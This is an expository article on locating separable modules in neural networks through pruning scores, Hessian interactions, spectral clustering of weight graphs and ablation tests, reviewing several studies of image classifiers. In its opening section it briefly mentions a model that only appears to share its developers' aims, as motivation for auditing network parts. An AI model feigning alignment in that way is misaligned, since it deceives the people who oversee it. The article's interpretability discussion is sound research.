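# Finding Separable Modules in Neural Networks by Pruning and Clustering Their Weights

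## Weights, pruning and what would count as a module

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers that nobody writes by hand. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes values from other neurons, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the products. It then passes on a single value, usually after a simple adjustment such as turning a negative total into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A large positive weight means one neuron strongly raises another's total, a negative weight means it lowers that total, and a weight of zero is the same as no connection.

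Training starts with random weights and adjusts them many thousands of times. Each time, it runs the network on examples, computes the loss (a number that grows as the outputs get worse) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The finished network may work very well, but nobody has decided what each weight is for. A network that recognizes both handwritten digits and handwritten letters might use two nearly separate sets of weights, one for each task, or it might use every weight for both, and its accuracy could be the same either way.

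Pruning a neural network means setting some of its weights, or whole neurons, to zero, usually those whose removal harms its performance least. Engineers developed pruning to make networks smaller and faster, but pruning well requires estimating how much each weight matters and how that changes once other weights are removed. These estimates contain information about which weights work together, so researchers can use them to sort the weights into clusters and then test whether any cluster does an identifiable job.

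There are practical reasons to hope that some networks are modular, though these reasons are not evidence that any are. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, connect modularity with robustness and ease of interpretation, because damage to one module need not make the whole network fail and critical points of failure are easier to spot. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, point out that modules would also make editing easier, since changing the weights behind one function leaves the others alone when each function has its own weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. If a network were modular, an auditor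 could examine the part behind a dangerous skill, and perhaps delete it, without first having to understand the rest.

### Choosing what to remove

The oldest pruning rule is to delete the weights closest to zero. It takes almost no computation, but it assumes that a small weight has a small effect. This can be wrong, because a small weight may multiply a large value or feed a neuron to which the output is very sensitive.

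In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed to score each weight by the damage its removal would do to the loss. Deleting every weight in turn and measuring the loss again would have taken far too long, so they estimated the damage from the shape of the loss around the trained network. If each weight $w_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta w_i$, the loss changes by

$$\delta L = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} H_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j \;+\; \dots$$

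Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$, and $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative that measures how that slope changes as weight $j$ changes. The Hessian matrix, $H$, is the square table of all these second derivatives.

Le Cun and colleagues then simplified. Training ends near a low point of the loss, where the slopes are zero, so the opening sum drops out. They treated the loss as roughly quadratic nearby, which removes everything after the terms written above. And they ignored the cross terms, those with $i \neq j$, on the assumption that deleting several weights costs the sum of what deleting each one costs. Deleting weight $i$ means a change of $-w_i$, so what remains is the importance score

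$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii}\, w_i^2 .$$

A weight scores high if it is large or if the loss curves sharply in its direction. Pruning by size alone treats the curvature as the same for every weight.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable parameters and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting parameters in order of the score raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size, and random deletion raised it too much to show on the same plot. With retraining afterwards, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or some 60%, with almost no change in performance. The more telling result for the study of modules is that the sum of the individual scores matched the actual rise in loss only for roughly the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. They attributed the later mismatch partly to the cross terms they had left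 out.

Another way to choose weights is to learn a mask, a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight, that marks which weights stay. The weights' values remain frozen. Csordás and colleagues chose a task, such as one of two operations that a network could perform, and trained the mask to keep the network accurate on that task while keeping few weights. Weight size and the importance score measure a weight's effect on the whole network, whereas a mask selects weights that are useful together for one task the researcher has named. This brings masks closer to the idea of a function, but the researcher has to think of the function beforehand. Training a mask is also a kind of learning, so a mask may assemble an ability that the network never used. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, note that masks can pick high-performing subnetworks even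 out of networks with random weights.

### What two removals cost together

The cross terms that Optimal Brain Damage leaves out are what turns pruning into a measure of relatedness. With them restored, the estimated cost of removing weights $i$ and $j$ together is

$$\delta L_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{jj} w_j^2 + H_{ij}\, w_i w_j .$$

The last piece is the interaction term. It has no factor of one half because $H_{ij}$ and $H_{ji}$ are equal and each contributes half.

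Take a network with two weights, $w = (2, 1)$, and let $H_{11} = 1$, $H_{22} = 4$ and $H_{12} = -1.9$. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by 2, since $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 1^2 = 2$. The interaction term is $-1.9 \times 2 \times 1 = -3.8$, so removing both raises the loss by only $2 + 2 - 3.8 = 0.2$. The weights therefore look equally worth keeping when judged one at a time, even though removing both does little harm.

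Two weights might push the output in opposite directions on almost every example, with about equal force. Removing only one leaves the other's effect uncancelled, while removing both hardly changes the output. If $H_{12}$ were $+1.9$ instead, the weights would push the same way, and removing both would raise the loss by 7.8, far more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. With no interaction, the joint increase would equal that sum, which is 4. Weights with a strong interaction of either sign depend on each other, so a clustering method can use the size of the interaction term as the strength of the link between them.

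Such interactions are common. In 1992 Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, reported that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they had examined, with many cross terms as large as the diagonal ones. One of their test cases was a nine-weight network for the XOR problem, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Pruning by size and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a different wrong weight, and in both cases retraining could not bring the error back to zero. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and at once adjusts the others to compensate, which increases the error by $w_q^2 / (2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$ for weight $q$. In the two-weight example it would delete the first weight and shrink the second from 1 to 0.05, for a total increase in error of 0.195.

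Pruning the smallest weights has stayed competitive with more elaborate ways of scoring weights. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) suspected that the elaborate scores lose their advantage because they assess each weight separately. They searched for sets of weights whose effects of removal cancel out, swapping weights in and out of the set, and did better than other methods when a large share of the weights had to be removed. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) applies the same formulation to much larger networks.

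Using interactions this way is difficult partly because the Hessian is so large. The 1989 digit reader had only about 2,600 parameters, but its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. For a network with a billion weights, the Hessian would have a billion billion. Researchers therefore approximate it, or measure how related neurons or larger parts are instead of individual weights. The method is also limited because second derivatives describe the effects of small changes, and setting a weight to zero may be a large change.

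*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of removing attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, three heads help to write "Mary". Removing those three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that measures one component at a time in the intact model. Tests that remove parts one at a time can therefore miss the dependence between parts that a search for modules is meant to find.

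Relatedness can also be defined in more than one reasonable way, and the choice affects the clusters. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) compares two ways of linking the channels of image networks (a channel is the output of one learned filter). One graph links channels that duplicate each other's information, and the other links channels that are informative in combination. Across three kinds of network, the first graph divided into clearer groups at every depth.

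### Three meanings of "modular"

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using "modular" in several senses. It can mean that a network's neurons form groups with dense or strong connections inside them and sparse or weak ones between them, the structure that graph clustering is used to find. It can mean that certain neurons become active together on the same inputs. It can also mean that the network contains parts with separable functions, so that disabling one part removes one ability and leaves the rest. From here on, "module" means only a part with a separable function.

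Béna and Goodman tested whether densely connected groups also have separable functions, using a small network with two halves that each received a different handwritten digit image. The right answer depended on whether the two digits had the same parity, so the halves needed to exchange only one bit of information. The experimenters set the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the halves, which also determined $Q$, the standard score for dense grouping. $Q$ compares the connections inside groups with those expected in a random graph. For two equal groups $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$, which cannot exceed 0.5. Even when $Q$ was above 0.4, meaning that fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections existed, the halves specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. This toy network is enough to refute the general inference from dense wiring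 to separable function.

Activity is no more reliable a guide. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison with a car's speedometer from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson. By watching the speedometer, you learn how fast the car is going but very little about what drives it. The needle moves whenever the wheels do, but the car would run just as well without it.

It also matters whether one groups neurons or weights. Csordás and colleagues prefer to look for modules among weights, because two functions can pass through the same neuron while using different weights to compute. They liken neurons to wires. Neurons are shared further in superposition, when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". Because the features have to share neurons, reading off one also picks up traces of others, an effect that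 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call interference.

The experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced superposition in small artificial networks, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. If superposition is widespread in those models, no way of grouping neurons will put every feature in a separate group. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that whether two functions can be separated is a different question. It may be possible to damage one function without the other even when they share every neuron.

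### From cluster to module

A cluster is any group of network parts that a measure of relatedness puts together. Calling it a module requires experiments on what it does. The basic method is ablation, which means disabling part of the network, by setting it to zero or replacing its values with neutral ones, to see what stops working.

Sufficiency means the cluster can perform its function with everything else disabled. Selectivity means disabling the cluster destroys its own function and spares others. The most demanding test is double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain injuries: ablating cluster A harms only function A, and ablating cluster B harms only function B. The usual example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* repeats, is that damage to Broca's area impairs speech production while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. Saha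 and colleagues call double dissociation the gold standard and complain that researchers often settle for checking which neurons respond more strongly to one function than another.

Suppose a network recognizes ten digits and ten letters, so guessing is right 10% of the time on either task, and someone has found two clusters in it. The invented figures below give accuracy in per cent.

| What remains of the network | Digits | Letters |
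|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98 | 97 |
| Cluster A alone | 95 | 12 |
| Cluster B alone | 11 | 94 |
| Everything except cluster A | 14 | 96 |
| Everything except cluster B | 97 | 9 |
| Everything except a random group of the same size | 90 | 89 |

These clusters pass the test, and Barez and colleagues propose scores to quantify such judgements. The sufficiency of cluster A for digits is its accuracy alone divided by that of the whole network, 95/98 or 0.97. Its necessity is the share of performance lost when it is removed, $1 - 14/98 = 0.86$. This score can't go much above 0.90, because the network would still get some digits right by guessing. Its specificity is the damage to digits as a share of all the damage from removing it, here 84 points out of 85, or 0.99. Cluster B scores as well for letters, while removing a random group of the same size mildly harms both tasks.

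Another network, with equally neat clusters, might give this:

| What remains of the network | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98 | 97 |
| Cluster A alone | 55 | 24 |
| Cluster B alone | 51 | 27 |
| Everything except cluster A | 79 | 49 |
| Everything except cluster B | 83 | 46 |
| Everything except a random group of the same size | 81 | 48 |

Letters are the more fragile task in this network, so someone who tested only cluster B could easily mistake it for a module for letters. Removing cluster B lowers performance by 51 points on letters and 15 on digits, a specificity of 0.77. But removing cluster A also hurts letters more than digits, and so does removing a random group, whose specificity for letters is 0.74. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a related problem called the resource artefact. If two tasks draw on one shared resource in different ways,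 mild damage can hurt one task more and severe damage the other, and the pair of results looks like evidence for two systems.

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far even a genuine double dissociation can be trusted. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separable components. Some lesions impaired its reading of concrete words, and others its reading of abstract ones. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* offers a statistical explanation for such cases, which is that randomly damaging a network many times produces a bell curve of results whose two tails look like opposite deficits. Bullinaria is less pessimistic, and attributes many of the reported counterexamples to differences in terminology or to very small networks, where a single neuron can act as a module. Yet he too obtained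 a strong double dissociation, between common irregular items and rare regular ones, from overall damage to a network without modules. Because one striking pair of lesions may be due to luck, it is sensible to compare a cluster with many random groups of the same size.

A network's design may itself produce clusters, and random groups drawn from the same network cannot reveal whether it did. Control networks, which are untrained or shuffled, go through the same analysis to test for this. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) studies simple networks at random initialisation and finds conditions under which the Hessian is already close to block-diagonal, meaning that the large interactions lie inside blocks of weights, such as those that feed one output. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) attributes this structure partly to training and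 partly to a "static force" that comes from matrix multiplication itself. A method that clusters weights by their interactions could therefore find clear clusters in an untrained network.

Masks need the same check because they can extract functions even from random weights. Béna and Goodman (2021) ran this check and found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. Evidence that training has put a function in a particular place has to come from that difference, not from a mask's accuracy on the trained network alone.

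## Clustering pruned image classifiers as graphs

Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, Shlomi Hod and colleagues also relied on comparing trained networks with scrambled ones in a series of experiments on image classifiers. They asked whether the weights of an ordinary trained network, with no data run through it, show groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) called such groups modules. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) replaced that paper with a larger set of experiments and used a more cautious term, clusterability, which refers only to the pattern of connections.

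### Turning a network into a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges), and each edge can have a number for its strength. Filan and colleagues made every neuron a vertex, including the input pixels and the outputs. They joined neurons in neighbouring layers with edges and set each edge's strength to the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons, so weights of 2 and −2 count the same. The graph leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums of inputs.

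Most of the networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They had 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, with almost 400,000 weights in total. Training lasted 20 passes through the data, followed by 20 more during which weights were gradually pruned until 90% were zero. The pruning had a biological rationale, since pressure to save connections is a plausible cause of modularity in living things.

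To score a division of the graph into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges between cluster $X_i$ and the rest of the network. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the weights of all the edges at each neuron in the cluster, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice, once for each end. Dividing by the volume prevents a division from scoring well just because it separates one weakly connected neuron from the rest. The n-cut divided by $k$ is the share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves it, averaged over the clusters.

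In a small example, neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ each feed both $b_1$ and $b_2$. The weights $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$ are 3, and $a_1b_2$ and $a_2b_1$ are 1. Each neuron's edge weights sum to 4, so the clusters $\{a_1,b_1\}$ and $\{a_2,b_2\}$ each have a volume of 8. The edges between the clusters have a total weight of 2, a quarter of each cluster's volume, so the n-cut is $2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5$. Dividing the network by layer, into $\{a_1,a_2\}$ and $\{b_1,b_2\}$, cuts every edge and gives an n-cut of 2.

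If both 3s are moved to $a_1$, it connects to $b_1$ and $b_2$ with strength 3, and $a_2$ connects to them with strength 1. The network has the same four weights as before, but no division is nearly as clean. The best division still pairs one $a$ with one $b$. The cluster $\{a_1,b_1\}$ then has a volume of 10, $\{a_2,b_2\}$ has a volume of 6, and the edges between them have a total strength of 4. The n-cut is $4/10 + 4/6$, or about 1.07.

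Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable in a large graph, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering. It starts from the table $A$ of edge strengths and a table $D$ that has each neuron's total edge strength on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From these it forms the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D-A)$, and computes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each of these eigenvectors assigns every neuron a number, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. In the original four-neuron network, the most informative eigenvector assigns $+1$ to $a_1$ and $b_1$ and $-1$ to $a_2$ and $b_2$, which gives the best division. A neuron's $k$ numbers are its coordinates in a $k$-dimensional space, where a standard algorithm, k-means, groups nearby neurons into $k$ clusters. The main experiments used $k = 12$.

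Spectral clustering always returns the number of clusters it is asked for, even from noise. As a control, the experimenters randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of each trained perceptron 50 times and clustered each result. A shuffled network has the same layers and the same weights as the original, including the zeros, but the weights are arranged differently. The probability that a trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles by chance is below 2%. The control would be useless for the four-neuron network, because two of the six ways of arranging its two 3s and two 1s give an n-cut of 0.5, so a third of all shuffles would match the original. Chance matches like these are not a concern with tens of thousands of weights.

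### How strongly the networks cluster

Before training, the perceptrons had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, lowered the average to 10.02, and pruning lowered it to 8.88. But sparse graphs are easier to divide regardless of what the network has learned, and shuffled versions of the pruned networks averaged 9.18. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute clusterability (a low n-cut) from relative clusterability (a lower n-cut than the shuffled networks). The table gives some of their results with 12 clusters, showing each n-cut divided by 12 as a percentage.

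| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Weight leaving clusters, trained / shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74.0% / 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 69.6% / 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87.2% / 83.6% | 0 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 10.27 | 10.07 | 85.6% / 83.9% | 0 of 5 |
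| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 67.8% / 30.0% | 0 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 52.8% / 66.5% | 5 of 5 |

The perceptrons' advantage over their shuffles is reliable but small. A repeat of the experiment used 10 clusters, ten new networks and 320 shuffles of each. Pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 7.14, against 7.40 for the shuffles. The gap is about seven times the standard deviation of the shuffles, so chance can't explain it. But about 71% of the weight of a trained network's cluster still leaves it, against 74% in a shuffled network. With a random division into ten equal groups, about 90% would leave. The trained networks improve on that by 19 percentage points, and the shuffled networks by 16. The 2020 paper itself describes the trained networks as still rather monolithic.

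If the ten clusters were equal in volume, an n-cut of 7.14 would correspond to a $Q$ of about 0.19, and the shuffled networks' 7.40 to about 0.16. The two halves of Béna and Goodman's networks barely specialised even at a $Q$ above 0.4. Comparing two groups with ten is rough, but the wiring of these perceptrons gives no reason to expect separate functions.

Dropout made the clusters clearer. This training method switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, here half of them, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. In the 10-cluster experiment, it lowered the share of weight leaving a cluster to 67%, while the shuffles stayed at 74%. This was surprising because dropout seemed likely to spread connections out and weaken the clusters. The effect was similar on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format, where the share was 65% for the trained networks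 and 73% for the shuffles.

The method failed with two clusters. None of the 40 perceptrons had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, although the n-cuts were low, between 0.31 and 0.33, with only about 16% of the weight running between clusters. This is probably because the algorithm was cutting the network by depth. Edges only join neighbouring layers, so a cut between two layers can give a low n-cut, and networks shuffled within layers can be cut the same way. If the network were evenly pruned and all surviving weights were equal in size, cutting between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, close to the measured values. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of clusters that is not too small, and they found the same pattern with 4, 7 and 10.

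The results also depended on the dataset. The 2020 paper, which used four clusters, included perceptrons trained on small grey versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. Of the ten trained without dropout, only one had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles. These networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly.

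Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, slide small learned filters across the picture. Their graphs had one vertex per channel, and each edge's weight was the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights connecting two channels. Pruning did not raise relative clusterability in small networks with three layers of 64 channels. These networks were trained on images of digits or clothing with four training methods. None of the 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, and the average n-cut was higher than that of the shuffles in every condition. The claim in the 2020 paper's title therefore doesn't hold for pruned networks in general.

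Results for a larger convolutional network, a version of the 16-layer VGG trained on full CIFAR-10 images, depended almost entirely on dropout. With dropout and pruning, 53% of the weight at a cluster left it, compared with 66% when the weights were shuffled. This difference was much larger than in the perceptrons. Without dropout, shuffling the pruned networks' weights reduced the n-cut by more than half, which means the trained networks were less clusterable than the shuffled ones.

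Such low n-cuts may be spurious. When Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the weights, some n-cuts were near zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. With L1 regularisation, which penalises the weights' absolute values, pruned MNIST perceptrons had a higher n-cut than their shuffles (10.06 against 2.72). Perhaps scattering a few large weights at random also leaves small groups almost disconnected. If so, trained networks sometimes fail to beat their shuffles mainly because the shuffles' n-cuts are spuriously low.

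The team also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, without pruning them. Each network had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but some of the differences were tiny. In VGG-16, 65.0% of the weight left its cluster, against 68.4% in the shuffles. The figures were 34.4% and 34.9% for ResNet-50, and 24.2% and 24.5% for Inception-V3. Inception's designers built it from parallel branches, which the shuffled versions also have, so nearly all of its clusterability comes from the design.

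### Whether the clusters reflect the task

To find out whether clusters are a side effect of training, Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks learned nothing, and before pruning their n-cuts were no lower than those of untrained networks. After pruning, their n-cuts were about the same as those of their shuffles (9.34 and 9.33). Fifty times as much training made no difference. But when the team reduced the dataset to 3,000 noise images, networks without dropout memorised every label. All ten of these networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, averaging 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles.

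So clusters appear when a network learns something, which is good evidence that the training procedure doesn't create them automatically. But the results also cast doubt on the hope that clusters correspond to meaningful subtasks. Networks that learned random labels for random images were slightly more clusterable than those that learned to read digits, even though random images have no strokes, loops or other parts for separate modules to handle.

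To check whether pruning alone creates the clusters, the team also shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning, which preserves the pattern of connections. These networks had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so pruning leaves a clusterable pattern of connections. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the sizes of the surviving weights matter too.

If clusters form because parts of a network compute separate things, tasks with separable parts should produce clearer clusters. To test this, Filan and colleagues squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In one version, the digits differed and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately before combining the results. In the other, both halves showed the same digit, which was the answer. Pruned networks trained to add the digits had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for shuffled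 versions of them. For networks trained on matching digits, the gap was much smaller, at 8.92 against 9.04.

The same experiment with clothing pictures was less convincing. The gap was 0.41 for the adding task and 0.35 for the matching one, and the networks that had to add had the higher n-cut. Small convolutional networks received the two images in separate colour channels instead of side by side. None of the 20 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Among the unpruned networks, four of the ten that had to add had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, as did none of the ten with matching images.

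Another failed prediction was that a network trained on a mixture of two kinds of images would have a lower n-cut than one trained on either kind alone, because different regions of the network would handle different kinds of input. The team tested this by mixing MNIST digits with drawn images of vertical lines, labelled with the number of lines. Without dropout, the n-cut for the mixture was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

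An algebra task gave one of the clearest positive results. The network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to output 512 polynomials, each the sum of a different selection from nine terms such as $x^2y$. Computing each term once and reusing it would make sense. Pruned networks had an n-cut of 8.01, against 9.30 for their shuffled versions, a larger gap than in any of the ordinary image perceptrons. In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) concludes that no simple theory predicts which datasets produce clusters.

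### What happens when part of a cluster is removed

The 2020 paper included a preliminary ablation experiment on one Fashion-MNIST perceptron, trained with dropout and divided into ten clusters. Removing a whole cluster would have done great damage whatever its function, so the experimenters removed only the part of a cluster in a single layer. They counted a part as important if it contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons, if removing it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and if this reduction was larger than that from removing each of 100 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Several parts met all three criteria, though many were too small or made little practical difference.

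They then removed important parts in pairs, a neuron-level version of measuring the combined damage from two removals. If removing $Y$ did no significant further damage once $X$ was gone, they inferred that everything useful in $Y$ came from $X$, and drew an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. By this method, parts of the same cluster in different layers seemed to pass information to each other. However, removing $Y$ could also do no significant further damage if removing $X$ had already reduced accuracy to near chance. The paper warns that it offers "almost no understanding of the specific function" of its modules.

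Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran the main test of function in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They reasoned that if a group of neurons alone carries out a necessary subtask, removing it should do unusual damage, a property they call importance. If the group carries out only one subtask, its neurons should respond to related things, which they call coherence. They divided perceptrons and smaller convolutional networks into 16 clusters and ImageNet networks into 32. They again treated each layer's part of a cluster separately, comparing it with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. They clustered neurons both by weights and by how closely their activity was correlated.

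"Finding Separable Modules in Neural Networks by Pruning and Clustering Their Weights" summarises importance in two ways that can easily appear to conflict. The Fisher statistic measures whether unusually many clusters rank near the top compared with their random groups, and it would be 0.98 if the clusters were no different from those groups. The effect measure describes the typical cluster. It is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the damage from removing the cluster and $\mu$ is the mean damage from removing the random groups, so 1 means no difference. Because the Fisher statistic uses logarithms, clusters near the top affect it far more than clusters near the bottom. If half the clusters in a network did more damage than all 19 of their random groups and the other half did less than all 19, the statistic would be about 1.86, well above the 0.98 expected by chance.

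These results are for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. The last two columns give effect measures like the one for importance, but for two measures of coherence.

| Network | Importance, Fisher statistic | Importance, effect measure | Difference between classes | Response to a tailored image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
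| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not given |

All five Fisher statistics for importance are significantly above chance, so clustering finds some groups of neurons that matter more than random ones. But in three of the five kinds of network, the average cluster was less important than neurons picked at random. The effect measure was 1.21 for VGG-16, which corresponds to about one and a half times the damage of a random group, and 0.68 for the CIFAR-10 network, which corresponds to about half.

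The measure of differences between classes is the closest to a test of selectivity. Hod and colleagues removed a cluster and compared the loss of accuracy on the class that suffered most with the loss on the class that suffered least. Removing a cluster devoted to recognizing cats, for example, should reduce accuracy on cats much more than on lorries. Removing a cluster usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. The CIFAR-10 network was a partial exception, with a Fisher statistic of 2.12 on this measure, so a minority of its clusters affected some classes much more than others.

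This rules out the simplest kind of modularity, in which each cluster handles one class. Clusters could still handle intermediate steps, because a group of neurons that detects curves or fur would serve many classes. The test for such modules used an optimisation procedure to draw an image that activates a whole cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can activate all the neurons in a cluster, they probably respond to related features. In the ImageNet networks, clusters based on weights responded more strongly to their tailored images than random groups did, by roughly 9% in VGG-16 and 13% in VGG-19. In the smaller networks, the differences were negligible or reversed.

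Clusters based on activity did far better on this test in the CIFAR-10 network, with responses around twice those of random groups. But the neurons in those clusters were grouped because they tend to be active together, so it is not surprising that a single picture can activate them together.

Hod and colleagues also studied perceptrons trained to add two digits shown side by side. They clustered the neurons in the first layer and mapped which pixels each cluster responded to. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups of neurons did so much less. This is the best evidence in these experiments that clusters can correspond to parts of a task. However, the team did not test whether the network could still read the right digit after removing the clusters that responded to the left half.

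### Near-copies, causes and effects

A cluster could be important just because its neurons all do the same job. Such neurons will have similar weights, so a clustering algorithm will tend to group them, and removing them all at once will do more harm than removing a random group that leaves some copies in place. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads can hide much of the effect of removing other heads by taking over their job.

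Hod and colleagues offer two arguments that redundancy does not fully explain these results. First, clustering by activity should find duplicates better than clustering by weights, yet it did not reliably find more important clusters. Second, they trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or L2 regularisation, both of which encourage redundancy. The Fisher statistics for importance rose slightly for clusters based on activity but fell for clusters based on weights, from 1.50 to 1.27 when the team clustered the whole network at once and from 1.15 to 0.94 when it clustered layer by layer. The layer-by-layer result is no better than chance, so the second argument is weaker for weights, which the graph method was meant to exploit. The paper's figures for the image tests on these networks can't be used to settle the question because they are almost identical to the ablation figures, presumably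 through a copying error.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found direct evidence that dropout creates near-copies of neurons. They studied 249 trained MNIST perceptrons with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, along with 500 untrained ones. Dropout raised $Q$ more than any other training method they tried, although they had expected it to reduce $Q$ by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but neurons within a cluster came to behave almost like replicas of each other. They suggest that this may also explain the effect of dropout on weight graphs, and note that it has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense.

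If dropout increases clustering by causing redundancy, much of the strongest evidence for clustering loses its interest. In pruned MNIST perceptrons with 12 clusters, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.90 with dropout and 0.30 without it, so about two thirds of the larger gap may be due to duplication. Without dropout, the VGG-type CIFAR-10 networks rarely clustered better than their shuffled versions. Redundancy caused by dropout can't explain the clusters in perceptrons trained without it, but those clusters differ from the shuffles by only a few percentage points.

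The main purpose of Lange and colleagues was to compare different ideas of what it means for two neurons to do similar things. They used four measures, each in two versions. Two of the measures, which they call upstream, concern what drives the neurons: whether their activity rises and falls together across images, and whether they are sensitive to the same pixels. The downstream measures concern what the neurons affect. One checks whether changing either neuron shifts the outputs in the same way. The other uses second derivatives of the loss, much as the interaction terms of pruning do, but with respect to the activities $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two neurons instead of two weights:

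$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{n=1}^{K} \frac{\partial^2 L_n}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on image $n$, and $K$ is the number of images. A large value means that the effect of changing one neuron depends strongly on the activity of the other.

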